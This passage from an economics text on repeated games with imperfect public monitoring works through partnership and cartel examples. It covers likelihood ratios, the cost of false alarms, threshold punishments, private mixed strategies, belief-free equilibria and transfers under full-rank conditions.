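| What the partners punish | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, 0.1 or 0.4 | 4 | 1.67 | 0.667 |
| Bad outcome, 0.35 or 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Collapse only, 0.02 or 0.16 | 8 | 1.86 | 0.794 |
| Angry letter, 0.0001 or 0.01 | 100 | 1.99 | 0.981 |
| Bad outcome, 0.6 or 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | none |

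The angry letter gives the highest payoff but requires the most patience.

### Punishing a large group

Collective punishment is much harder in larger groups because each member suffers from everyone's false alarms. Suppose each of n members has a separate public signal that is bad with probability 0.1 if that member works and 0.4 if that member shirks. As before, everyone gets 2 if all work and can gain 1 by shirking. If the whole group risks punishment whenever any member's signal is bad, false alarms reduce each member's payoff by n/3 per period. With six members, this loss equals the entire payoff of 2.

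The group could instead punish only when every member's signal is bad at once. One member shirking still makes this four times as likely, so the payoff lost to punishment falls back to 1/3, whatever the group's size. But the signals are rarely all bad at once, so δ must be close to 1. When everyone works, it happens once in 100 periods with two members, and δ must be at least 0.952. With ten members it happens once in ten billion periods, and 1 − δ must be no more than about one in two billion.

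Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study large groups where the noise about each player is independent. They find that cooperation requires much stricter conditions in co-linear equilibria, which generalize strongly symmetric ones. The individual signals in the example carry information about who shirked, but a group that can only punish everyone together makes poor use of it.

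### Thresholds and all-or-nothing punishment

To get the best symmetric payoff, the partners should not make the punishment increase smoothly as the signal gets worse, even when the signal can take any value in a range, as many signals such as prices or output can.

The value equation and the incentive constraint are both linear in the size of the punishment, so each unit of punishment after signal y lowers the partners' expected payoff by p(y | a) and adds p(y | a) × [l(y) − 1] to deterrence. Any signal worth punishing should therefore be punished as harshly as possible before any signal with a lower likelihood ratio is punished. Signals with high ratios then lead to the worst equilibrium and signals with low ratios lead back to the best one, with at most the borderline signals needing something in between. The same rule appears in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which holds that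 the most powerful test with a given rate of false alarms rejects when the likelihood ratio is above some level.

Fudenberg and Levine prove this for a signal whose likelihood ratio rises steadily as the signal gets worse. The two lists are then the signals on either side of a single threshold. If the signal is smoothly distributed, the players don't need a die, because they can make punishment as rare as they like by moving the threshold.

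Pearce and colleagues prove a much more general version, the bang-bang theorem, in the paper that introduced self-generation. Under certain conditions, the continuation payoffs of an efficient equilibrium must always be extreme points of the set of equilibrium payoffs, that is, points that do not lie between two others in the set. In a strongly symmetric equilibrium of the partnership, both partners always have the same payoff, so the set is a line segment and its extreme points are its ends, 0 and v.

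The theorem simplifies the cartel problem. Green and Porter's firms had to choose a trigger price and the length of a price war. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that some optimal symmetric agreement uses only two output levels and two sets of prices. The firms switch from low to high output when the price is in the first set, and from high to low when it is in the second. So they need to remember only which output they are currently producing, and a price war can last for a random time instead of a fixed one.

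*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) applies the threshold rule to a game between two firms. Each firm earns 25 if both restrict output and 16 if neither does, and a firm that expands alone earns 28. The public signal is 20 plus noise if both restrict output and 18 plus noise if one of them expands. The noise follows a two-sided exponential distribution with spread β, so the likelihood ratio reaches its maximum, e^(2/β), at every signal below 18.

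Measured from the payoff of 16, cooperation is worth 9 and the deviation gain is 3, so the ratio must exceed 1.33. The formula then gives the following:

| Spread of the noise, β | Highest likelihood ratio | Best symmetric payoff, as a share of the gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.65 | 49% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0 |

Aoyagi and Fréchette get the same shares at δ = 0.9 by solving for the best threshold directly. When β is above about 7, the ratio is below 1.33 and the firms cannot sustain symmetric cooperation at any discount factor.

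### Noise with an unlimited likelihood ratio

If there are finitely many signals and each can occur when everyone cooperates, the highest likelihood ratio is finite, so false alarms lower payoffs at every δ. Aoyagi and Fréchette's exponential noise also keeps the ratio finite, although their signal is continuous, because a signal far below 18 is no stronger evidence of deviation than one just below it.

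Normally distributed noise behaves differently. Suppose the partners' output is distributed as in Mirrlees's example, with a mean of 1 if both work and 0 if one shirks, and a variance of 1. The likelihood ratio of output x is e^(0.5 − x), which grows without limit as output falls. The partners punish if output is below a threshold, and a lower threshold gives a stronger test:

| Threshold | False alarm probability, P | Detection probability, Q | Q/P | Best payoff | Lowest δ |
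|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.54 | 0.656 |
| −1 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 7.0 | 1.83 | 0.801 |
| −2 | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 16.9 | 1.94 | 0.960 |
| −3 | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 42.6 | 1.98 | 0.997 |

More patient partners can use the lower thresholds further down the table. As δ approaches 1, the threshold can fall without limit, the ratio grows without limit, and the payoff approaches 2. Patience therefore helps when the noise is normal, because it lets the partners use stronger evidence. Fudenberg and Levine explain that the bound on punishments, which rules out Mirrlees's scheme at any fixed δ, stops mattering as δ approaches 1, because a tiny loss of future payoff is then enough to deter shirking.

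The loss from false alarms shrinks slowly as δ rises. At δ = 0.9, the best threshold is about −1.52 and each partner loses 0.10 of the payoff of 2. At δ = 0.99, the best threshold is about −2.55 and the loss is 0.037. At δ = 0.999, the loss is still 0.018.

The partners would also need to know how likely extreme outcomes are. At δ = 0.99 the best threshold produces a false alarm about once in 5,000 periods, so they would have little experience to estimate that probability from. If the noise is actually exponential in the far tail, lowering the threshold does not give them stronger evidence, and the loss from false alarms stops falling.

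## Signal sensitivity when players mix their actions

The formula for the cost of false alarms assumes that both partners work for sure. How much one partner's shirking changes the signal, however, depends on what the other partner does. In the original partnership, shirking raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.3 if the other partner works but by only 0.2 if the other partner shirks. Some projects have the opposite pattern. Suppose each partner can usually cover for the other, so that the project seldom fails unless both shirk:

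| Actions | Bad signal, original partnership | Bad signal, backup partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One shirks | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Both shirk | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The payoffs are the same in both partnerships. In the backup partnership, if one partner works, shirking by the other raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.2 to 0.3, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If one partner shirks, shirking by the other raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, a ratio of 3. So the signal is a much better test of one partner's effort when the other shirks.

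If both partners always work, the ratio is 1.5 and the best strongly symmetric payoff is 2 − 1/0.5 = 0, however patient they are. They can do better if each occasionally shirks on purpose.

### The likelihood ratio at a mixed profile

At a mixed action profile α, the players randomize independently, so the signal distribution is an average of the distributions at the pure profiles, weighted by the chance α(a) of each:

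p(y | α) = Σ α(a) p(y | a)

To measure a deviation by player i, hold the other players' mixture α₋ᵢ fixed and compare two of player i's own actions:

l(y | α) = p(y | a′ᵢ, α₋ᵢ) / p(y | aᵢ, α₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is an action that player i is supposed to use with positive probability, and a′ᵢ is the alternative.

If each partner in the backup partnership shirks with probability s, a bad signal has probability 0.2(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.2 + 0.1s when a given partner works and 0.3(1 − s) + 0.9s = 0.3 + 0.6s when that partner shirks. The likelihood ratio of a bad signal is

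l(s) = (0.3 + 0.6s) / (0.2 + 0.1s)

which rises from 1.5 when the other partner always works to 3 when the other partner always shirks.

The partners' incentives also change. A partner who randomizes must expect exactly the same payoff from working as from shirking, so the incentive constraint must hold with equality. If the punishment after a bad signal were slightly smaller, the partner would always shirk, and if it were slightly larger, the partner would always work. The rest of the earlier derivation goes through as before, and gives

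v = u(α) − g / (l(α) − 1)

where u(α) is the current payoff from the prescribed action, here working, against a partner who follows the mixture. In general g also depends on the mixture, but in the partnership it is always 1.

A partner who works gets 2 if the other works and −1 if the other shirks, or 2 − 3s on average. The best strongly symmetric payoff at a given s is therefore

v(s) = 2 − 3s − (2 + s) / (1 + 5s)

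### Shirking on purpose

Raising s lowers the payoff from working but also makes bad signals more informative, which reduces the loss from false alarms:

| Chance that each shirks, s | Likelihood ratio | Payoff from working | Loss from false alarms | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| 0.146 | 1.81 | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 2.09 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
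| 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The best choice satisfies (1 + 5s)² = 3, so s is about 0.146 and each partner's payoff is about 0.32. Each partner shirks about one time in seven, and the threat of permanent shirking can support this if δ is at least about 0.947.

In the original partnership, mixing only hurts, because shirking on purpose lowers payoffs and also weakens the signal. The ratio for a bad signal is 4 if the other partner works but only 1.5 if the other partner shirks. The formula becomes 2 − 3s − (1 + 3s)/(3 − s), which falls from 1.67 at s = 0 to 1.06 at s = 0.146. In general, the ratio at a mixed profile lies between its values when the other partner works and when the other partner shirks, so mixing can help only if the ratio is larger when the other partner shirks.

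Even then the gain may be small. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same payoffs with bad-signal probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Although the ratio is higher if the other partner shirks (4.5) than if the other partner works (2), mixing raises the average payoff that very patient partners can achieve only from 1 each to (7 − √15)/3, or about 1.04. The best mixture has each partner shirk about 5% of the time. Mixing is worth more in the backup partnership because false alarms there reduce payoffs so much when partners do not mix.

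The partners can get at most 0.32 each if they treat each other alike. If they take turns, with one working while the other shirks, their payoffs add up to 2, and a bad signal can shift future payoff from the partner who was supposed to work to the other. Very patient partners can then average almost 1 each. No perfect public equilibrium gives them a total above 2. If both work with positive probability, a bad signal must lower both partners' future payoffs, and the formula limits their total to about 0.64. If one of them shirks for sure, their current payoffs add up to at most 2.

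### Checking a partner's work

The partners waste information if they respond to a bad signal the same way regardless of their own actions. A bad signal is strong evidence that the other partner shirked only if one has shirked oneself. The other partner cannot see one's own action, so a strategy that depends on it must be a private strategy.

In *Check Your Partners' Behavior by Randomization*, Kandori (1999) compares the idea to random auditing, in which a tax authority learns a lot from few observations by choosing at random whom to inspect. In the backup partnership, a partner inspects the other by shirking, which makes the probability of a bad signal 0.3 if the other is working and 0.9 if the other is shirking.

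The partners can use this with a simple machine, a strategy with two states. Each partner has their own state, which the other cannot see:

- In the cooperative state, the partner shirks with a small probability s and otherwise works. After shirking and seeing a bad signal, the partner moves to the punishment state. After any other combination, the partner stays.
- In the punishment state, the partner shirks. After a good signal, the partner returns to the cooperative state with probability r, and after a bad signal the partner stays.

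Let V be partner 1's average payoff when partner 2 is in the cooperative state, and V′ when partner 2 is in the punishment state. Suppose partner 2 is in the cooperative state. If partner 1 works, partner 2 starts punishing with probability 0.3s, and if partner 1 shirks, with probability 0.9s. For partner 1 to be indifferent, both choices must give V:

- working: V = (1 − δ)(2 − 3s) + δ[V − 0.3s(V − V′)]
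- shirking: V = (1 − δ)(3 − 3s) + δ[V − 0.9s(V − V′)]

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 1 − δ = 0.6δs(V − V′). Substituting this into the first equation gives

V = 2 − 3s − 0.3/0.6 = 1.5 − 3s

The loss from false alarms is g/(l − 1), which is 0.5 with l = 3. In the public equilibrium, s had to be large enough to raise the ratio l, but here l is 3 however small s is, and a smaller s only makes inspections rarer.

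The punishment state must also leave partner 1 indifferent. While partner 2 punishes, partner 1 gets −1 from working and 0 from shirking, and the chance of a good signal is 0.7 or 0.1:

- working: V′ = −(1 − δ) + δ[V′ + 0.7r(V − V′)]
- shirking: V′ = δ[V′ + 0.1r(V − V′)]

Subtracting gives 1 − δ = 0.6δr(V − V′), which is the earlier condition with r in place of s, so the two probabilities are equal. Partner 1's payoff in this state is V′ = 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. Putting V and V′ back into the condition leaves one equation for s:

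(1 − δ)/δ = 0.8s − 1.8s²

It has a solution if δ is at least about 0.918. The smaller solution gives the higher payoff:

| δ | Chance of shirking, s | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.189 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.080 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.013 | 1.46 |
| 0.999 | 0.0013 | 1.50 |

As δ approaches 1, s approaches 0 and the payoff approaches 1.5. Rare inspections are enough because a patient partner cares a lot about the future. At δ = 0.99, moving to the punishment state lowers the other partner's payoff by the equivalent of 128 units today, so shirking needs to raise the chance of punishment by only 0.0078 to cancel a gain of 1. At δ = 0.95, the payoff is already higher than the partners can average in any perfect public equilibrium.

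Each partner is indifferent between working and shirking whether the other is cooperating or punishing, so following the machine is optimal whatever that partner believes about the other's state. Starting a punishment also doesn't lower the punisher's payoff, because each partner's payoff depends only on the other's state.

Private strategies do not help in the original partnership. In that partnership, the strongest evidence that a partner shirked is a bad signal after one's own work, with a ratio of 4, and partners who always work see it without having to shirk.

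### Why one's own action adds information

A partner who knows the mixture knows how often the other shirks, but can learn more from the signal about what the other did in a given period by also considering their own action in that period. In the backup partnership at s = 0.146, the detectability of a partner's shirking is 0.0625 if the other partner worked in that period and 1.71 if the other partner shirked. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.30, compared with 0.18 if the partners look only at the signal.

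The difference arises because squaring is convex. When one partner works and the signal is bad, the other partner has also worked about 80% of the time and shirked about 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio difference is −0.5 in the first case and −2 in the second. A partner who ignores their own action sees only the weighted average, −0.81. Detectability averages the squares of these differences, and the average of the squares is at least as large as the square of the average. Here the average of the squares is 1.02 and the square of the average is 0.65.

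This is the same kind of gain as the one from distinguishing collapses from setbacks, except that here the players already have the extra information. It disappears only if each signal's likelihood ratio is the same for all of a player's own actions.

When punishment destroys value, the highest ratio matters more than the average. A pooled ratio is an average of two ratios, so it cannot exceed the larger one. Shirking on purpose can therefore raise the public ratio only part of the way from 1.5 to 3, and each increase in shirking lowers the current payoff. Private strategies can use the full ratio of 3 with almost no shirking.

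The contrast is larger if the project almost never fails unless both partners shirk. Suppose the bad-signal probabilities are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.9. Partners who always work still have a ratio of 1.5 and a best strongly symmetric payoff of 0. By shirking about 8% of the time, they can raise that payoff to 1.50. With the two-state machine, the ratio is 30 and their payoff approaches 1.97 as they become more patient.

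### How far private strategies can go

The backup partnership is a variation on a well-known problem that Radner, Myerson and Maskin described in 1986, a partnership in which public strategies fall short of efficiency by a fixed amount however patient the partners are. Kandori showed that partners in a version of that game can reach efficiency if they randomize and base later play on both the signal and their own action. In *Private Strategy and Efficiency* (2000), Obara constructed a sequence of partnership games with two signals and two actions in which private strategies approach the efficient outcome, while the payoffs of all perfect public equilibria shrink to what the partners would get by playing the game once.

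*Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) extended the approach to repeated prisoner's dilemmas in general, where, as in the partnership, each player is tempted to shirk but both do better if both work. Its strategy also has two states, and each player's best strategy does not depend on the other's state.

In one example, each partner gets 1 if both work and 0 if both shirk, while a partner who shirks alone gets 2 and leaves the other with −6. A signal Y appears with probability 1/3 if both partners do the same thing and never if only one shirks. When both are supposed to work, the absence of Y is evidence of shirking. Its probability is 2/3 if both work and 1 if one shirks, a ratio of 1.5. The formula then gives 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, so symmetric cooperation fails. Mixing makes this worse, because a partner who works while the other shirks gets −6.

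If a partner has just shirked and then sees Y, however, the other partner must have shirked too. The likelihood ratio is infinite, so nobody who works is ever punished by mistake. Both partners also know that both of them shirked, and they can respond by shirking forever. The calculation in the *Supplement to "Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited"* (2006) comes down to one condition on q, the probability that each partner shirks:

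(1 − δ)(1 + 5q) = δ × (q/3) × (1 − 7q)

The left side is the gain from shirking today, which is 1 if the partner works and 6 if the partner shirks. On the right, the shirker loses the whole future payoff, 1 − 7q, if the partner also shirks and Y appears. The condition has a solution if δ is at least 0.992. At δ = 0.992, q is about 0.041 and each partner gets about 0.71. At δ = 0.999, q is about 0.003 and each partner gets about 0.98, close to the 1 they would get by always working.

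The supplement also covers a version in which the other outcome comes in two variants, X1 and X2, that give slight evidence of who shirked. A small number ε measures the strength of this evidence. Sufficiently patient partners can now use public strategies to punish only the more suspect partner. An earlier draft by Kandori and Obara (2003) describes examples of this kind, where the folk theorem holds, and examples with too few signals for it to hold. But when ε is small, the evidence is so weak that one of the partners needs enormous rewards or punishments. So for any fixed δ, no perfect public equilibrium gives a positive symmetric payoff if ε is small enough. The private strategy ignores the difference between X1 and X2, so it gives the same payoff at every ε.

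These results depend on how players randomize. A player can randomize afresh in each period, as the partners have done so far, or draw a complete plan for the whole game at the start. *Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies* (2002) shows that restricting players to public strategies has no effect if they draw complete plans. For example, a player might draw at random between a plan to shirk today and punish a bad signal and a plan to work today and forgive it. Each plan depends only on public signals, but the player behaves as if remembering today's action. The restriction matters in perfect public equilibrium because players there randomize afresh each period.

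The large gains in these examples arise where the players cannot easily tell who deviated. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compare public equilibria with the most that players could achieve if a mediator saw the signals privately and told each player what to do, which is also an upper limit for private strategies. When players have finitely many actions and any two players' deviations are distinguishable, the payoff lost to imperfect monitoring is roughly proportional to √(1 − δ) in both cases, and the mediator can improve on this by at most a logarithmic factor. Private strategies may therefore help at a given δ, but they do not make inefficiency vanish at a fundamentally faster rate as δ approaches 1. This result does not cover the backup partnership, because a bad signal there is equally likely whichever partner shirks.

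### The need for exact indifference

Players mix only if they are exactly indifferent, and in a repeated game their indifference depends on the exact discount factor. Suppose both partners in the backup partnership use the machine designed for δ = 0.95, with s = 0.080, but partner 1's true discount factor is 0.96. Partner 1 then does best by always working. Because a partner who never shirks never inspects, partner 2 can shirk without any risk of punishment. If partner 1's discount factor is 0.94 instead, partner 1 does best by always shirking.

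Cavounidis and colleagues address this worry with a stricter definition of equilibrium. In a Blackwell equilibrium, each player's strategy must stay optimal at every discount factor above some threshold. The name comes from a criterion that David Blackwell introduced for single-person decision problems in 1962. The definition suits players who know they will interact for a long time but not exactly how long, or groups whose members differ in patience.

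They prove that, if the players have no public randomizing device such as a die, then for almost all payoffs and signal probabilities a perfect public equilibrium of this kind uses only pure action profiles and equilibria of the stage game. Consider a player who mixes between two actions at every δ in some range. The difference between the two total payoffs must be zero throughout that range:

d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + … = 0

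where d₀ is the difference in today's payoff and d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences in expected payoff in later periods. A power series that equals zero on a whole interval must have every coefficient equal to zero. So the two actions must give the same payoff today and the same expected payoff in each later period.

The partnership fails the first of these tests, because shirking always gives 1 more today. The argument does not depend on whether strategies are public, so it rules out the two-state machine as well as the public mixture. In other games, two actions may happen to give the same payoff today. But later play must respond to the signal to deter deviations, and the two actions generally lead to different signals, so their later payoffs match only by coincidence.

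Pure strategies can pass the test easily. In the original partnership, Levin's strategy of working after a good signal and shirking after a bad one is optimal at every δ above about 0.91, with no adjustment. Its payoff approaches 1.6 as δ approaches 1, slightly below the best strongly symmetric payoff of 1.67. The backup partnership loses more because all its strongly symmetric equilibria with positive payoffs involve mixing, so the partners would have to rely on arrangements with pure actions, such as taking turns.

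### Whether such equilibria would last

Another objection is that players have no positive reason to follow the machine. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, studies equilibria in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other player has seen and done. He counts Kandori and Obara's private strategies among them. He imagines a large population playing such an equilibrium while a few people try something else.

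In the backup partnership, someone who always shirks earns as much against the machine as the machine earns against itself, because the machine makes its opponents indifferent. But two people who always shirk each get 0, while the machine gets a negative payoff against someone who always shirks, since it sometimes works while its partner shirks. People who always shirk therefore do better than machine players in any mixed population, and they spread. Heller proves a general version of this result for games with private signals. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the belief-free equilibrium in which everybody always shirks survives even a weak test of stability.

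Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, reaches a similar conclusion without evolution, by assuming that each player's payoffs contain a small private element. John Harsanyi gave the standard defence of mixing, which is that players whose tastes vary slightly can produce the same probabilities without deliberately randomizing. A partner might shirk on days when work is most unpleasant, and the other partner would see only that shirking happens about one time in seven. Barton shows that this defence does not extend to belief-free equilibria. A partner using the machine should work in the cooperative state and shirk in the punishment state, but the comparison between working and shirking is the same in both. Once one action is even slightly more attractive, the partner chooses it in both states, and the threat of punishment disappears.

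This objection applies less to the public mixture. After a bad signal, a partner who sees the die select permanent shirking expects the other to shirk too, and so strictly prefers to shirk. The partners are indifferent only when they are supposed to randomize.

As a partial reply, Barton suggests keeping the private equilibria but changing the model slightly, so that a player's private information either affects that player's payoffs or is correlated with what others know. One version introduces what Barton calls atonement, where a player who has deviated later behaves differently from one who has not. Public strategies do not allow this, because both kinds of player have seen the same public signals.

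Kandori developed weakly belief-free equilibria, in which a player needs correct beliefs about what the other player saw in the previous round. Heller notes that if the players' private signals are sufficiently correlated, some of these equilibria give strict incentives, sustain substantial cooperation and are evolutionarily stable. When Heller wrote, it was an open question whether cooperation can be stable in the prisoner's dilemma when the signals are independent given the actions.

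In *Randomization, Communication and Efficiency in Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (2001), Kandori lets players send messages and proves a folk theorem under much weaker conditions on the signals than public strategies require. For almost all symmetric games with at least four players, the theorem needs no more signals than it would if players could see each other's actions. Heller studies related equilibria in which players report private signals. The players strictly prefer the prescribed actions and are indifferent only about whether to report truthfully, which he argues is enough to make the equilibria stable.

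Sugaya and Takahashi showed in 2013 that, in general, only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in how the players monitor each other. Heller combines this result with his own theorem to suggest that always shirking is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust to small changes in both the monitoring and the behaviour of other players.

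## Moving payoffs between players instead of destroying them

Private strategies reduce the payoff lost to false alarms only if the partners keep track of their own hidden actions and stay exactly indifferent. Partners who rely on public signals can instead respond to a bad signal by lowering one partner's future payoff and raising the other's by the same amount, so a false alarm does not reduce their total payoff. Whether this transfer can also deter shirking depends on whether the signal gives any indication of who shirked.

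### Why one shared signal rules out transfers

Suppose the original partners agree that after a bad signal, partner 1 will work for a while and partner 2 will shirk. This gives partner 1 a reason to avoid bad signals, but partner 2 gains from them and can make them more likely by shirking. As Wolitzky notes, a bad signal is equally strong evidence of shirking by either partner, so a transfer that strengthens one partner's incentive to work weakens the other's.

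A short calculation gives the cost. Let x_i(y) be the change in partner i's continuation payoff after signal y, measured in units of today's payoff. (In average payoffs the change is (1 − δ)/δ times x_i.) Deterring shirking takes the same loss as in the symmetric case, so for each partner

x_i(good) − x_i(bad) ≥ 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33

Adding the two constraints shows that the partners' combined future payoff must be at least 6.67 lower after a bad signal than after a good one. If they are in the equilibrium with the highest total, the total cannot rise after a good signal, so it must fall by at least 6.67 after a bad one. When both work, a bad signal occurs in one period in ten, so the expected loss is at least 0.67 per period. Transfers do not reduce this loss, because they cancel out in the sum. The partners' total is therefore at most 4 − 2/3, or 3.33, which is what they get in the best strongly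 symmetric equilibrium.

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) finds the same kind of limit in a partnership where effort is continuous. The probability that the project succeeds equals the sum of the two efforts, up to 1. Each partner gets 1 from a success and loses q times the square of their own effort. With q = 2.8, each partner gets 0.268 in the one-period equilibrium and could get 0.357 if both chose the best common effort. In the repeated game, the average of the two partners' equilibrium payoffs is at most 0.3 at every discount factor below 1.

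The partners can reach 0.3 by overworking. Each puts in an effort of 0.5 instead of the efficient 0.357, which makes success certain, so a failure means that somebody held back. The partners respond to a failure by returning to the one-period effort forever. This avoids false alarms but wastes effort.

Radner and colleagues contrast partnerships with the relationship between an employer and a worker, where only the worker's effort is hidden. Radner had shown that patient players can get close to efficiency in such relationships. A player with hidden effort needs rewards after good outcomes and punishments after bad ones, and the two must average out to the payoff the players are trying to sustain. If only the worker's effort is hidden, the rewards can come out of the employer's payoff. If both partners' efforts are hidden and they share one signal, both need their rewards at the same time,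 so their average payoffs must lie below the efficient frontier to leave room for those rewards.

### Finding the limit one weighting at a time

*Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) presents a general method for calculating such limits by replacing the repeated game with a collection of one-period problems.

Give each player i a weight λ_i. For a current action profile α, look for payoffs v_i and future changes x_i(y) that make the weighted payoff Σ λ_i v_i as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

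1. Each player's payoff is today's payoff plus the expected future change: v_i = u_i(α) + Σ p(y | α) x_i(y).
2. No player gains by deviating, once the future changes are taken into account.
3. After every signal, the weighted sum of the changes, Σ λ_i x_i(y), is zero or negative.

Under the third condition, later play can transfer weighted payoff between players or destroy it, but cannot create it. The maximal score for those weights is the highest value over all action profiles. It cannot exceed the highest weighted payoff that any profile gives today, and a profile attains its own weighted payoff only if transfers alone can enforce it. The discount factor does not appear because changes in later payoffs are measured in units of today's payoff.

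Each score defines the half-space of all payoffs whose weighted sum is no higher than the score. In an earlier working paper, *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) prove that, at every discount factor, all perfect public equilibrium payoffs lie in the region where all the half-spaces overlap. They also prove that if this region has full dimension (for two players, if it has positive area), the equilibrium payoffs fill it as δ approaches 1.

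The first part follows from the recursive structure of equilibrium. In the equilibrium with the highest weighted payoff, the continuation payoffs are also equilibrium payoffs, so none has a higher weighted sum. This equilibrium therefore meets all three conditions, and its weighted payoff cannot exceed the score. Fudenberg and colleagues extended the method to regions without full dimension.

For the original partnership, these weights determine the region (mixing does not raise any of the scores):

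| Weight on partner 1 | Weight on partner 2 | Best current actions | Score | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both work | 3.33 | v₁ + v₂ ≤ 3.33 |
| 1 | 2 | Both work, or only partner 2 shirks | 5 | v₁ + 2v₂ ≤ 5 |
| 0 | 1 | Only partner 2 shirks | 3 | v₂ ≤ 3 |
| −2.5 | 1 | Only partner 2 shirks, or both shirk | 0 | v₂ ≤ 2.5v₁ |

The negative weight in the last row measures how well partner 2 can do while partner 1 does badly. Partner 2 gains most when partner 1 works alone, but partner 1 will work alone only if rewarded after good signals, and that reward also raises partner 1's payoff.

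These limits, and the same limits with the partners' roles swapped, leave a region with corners at (0, 0), (0.83, 2.08), (1.67, 1.67) and (2.08, 0.83). Patient partners who could see each other's actions could reach almost everything in a larger region, with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2.67), (2, 2) and (2.67, 0). The shared signal lowers the highest equal payoffs from (2, 2) to (1.67, 1.67) and also rules out very unequal divisions.

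### A separate signal for each partner

Wolitzky shows how transfers restore efficiency in a case where each partner has their own public signal and the partners can pay each other money at the end of each period. Each partner's signal is bad with probability 0.1 if that partner works and 0.4 if that partner shirks, independently of the other.

Both partners work in every period, and a partner whose own signal is bad pays the other 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Shirking gains a partner 1 but raises the expected payment by 0.3 × 3.33 = 1, so it brings no net gain. On average, a partner who works pays 0.33 per period and receives 0.33 from the other. Each therefore gets exactly 2 on average, because false alarms, though as common as before, only transfer money between the partners.

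The partners must also be willing to pay. If anyone refuses, both shirk forever, so refusing saves 3.33 today and costs 2 in every later period. Paying is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × 3.33 ≤ 2δ

which holds when δ is at least 0.625. These partners get more than those who punish each other together, and need slightly less patience than the 0.667 required there.

The same scheme works in the group of six, where collective punishment used up the whole gain from cooperating. If each member instead gives the other five a total of 3.33 after their own bad signal, everyone gets 2.

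Combining two signals into one can remove this advantage. In an investment game from *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, two competing capitalists may both be worse off if their firms merge and they split the profits.

### When transfers can enforce any efficient action

The separate signals work because partner 1's shirking and partner 2's shirking change the signal distribution in different ways. In general, each player i has a matrix with one row for each of their actions, containing the probabilities of all the signals when the others follow the profile α. The profile has individual full rank for player i if no row is a linear combination of the others. Some assignment of continuation payoffs to signals then makes player i indifferent among all of their actions, so the others can always give player i a reason to do as agreed.

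Pairwise full rank applies the same test to the stacked rows of two players, i and j. One combination of these rows is always redundant, because both players' rows produce the same distribution when both players follow the profile. The condition allows no other redundancy, so the rank must equal the number of i's actions plus the number of j's actions, minus 1.

For two partners with two actions each, the required rank is 3, so there must be at least three signals. When both work, the separate signals give these rows:

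| | Both signals good | Only partner 1's bad | Only partner 2's bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Partner 1 shirks | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Partner 2 shirks | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

No row is a combination of the other two, so the rank is 3. With the single shared signal, the last two rows are identical, so the rank is 2.

Under pairwise full rank, continuation payoffs can make players i and j both indifferent among their actions while any chosen weighted sum of the two players' continuation payoffs stays fixed. With more than two players, doing this for every pair is enough, because a chain of transfers between pairs can keep the weighted sum fixed for the whole group.

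Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) prove a folk theorem under conditions of this kind in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. One version requires that the feasible payoffs above each player's guaranteed minimum form a set of full dimension, and that every efficient action profile have pairwise full rank. Patient enough players can then sustain any payoffs in the interior of that set that give everyone more than some equilibrium of the one-period game does. In the partnership, that equilibrium gives each partner 0, which each can also guarantee by shirking. So with separate signals, very patient partners can get almost any feasible pair of positive payoffs, including pairs close to (2, 2), without using money.

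Pairwise full rank can fail simply because players have many actions and there are few signals. Pairwise identifiability is a weaker condition that lets some of a player's own actions be indistinguishable, as long as the two players' deviations can still be told apart. If a pure profile satisfies this condition and players can be induced to follow the profile, transfers alone are enough to induce them. Songzi Du found a mistake in the original proof of this result, and Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin replaced the proof in an *Erratum* that leaves the result unchanged.

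### Transfers without money

Without money, partners can transfer payoff only by changing what they do later, which can reduce their total payoff. If partner 1 works alone for a period, for example, partner 2 gains 1 compared with mutual work but partner 1 loses 3. Patient partners can make the total loss very small because they do not have to settle every bad signal immediately. Each bad signal slightly shifts the division of future payoffs they aim for, and most of these shifts cancel out because both partners get bad signals about equally often.

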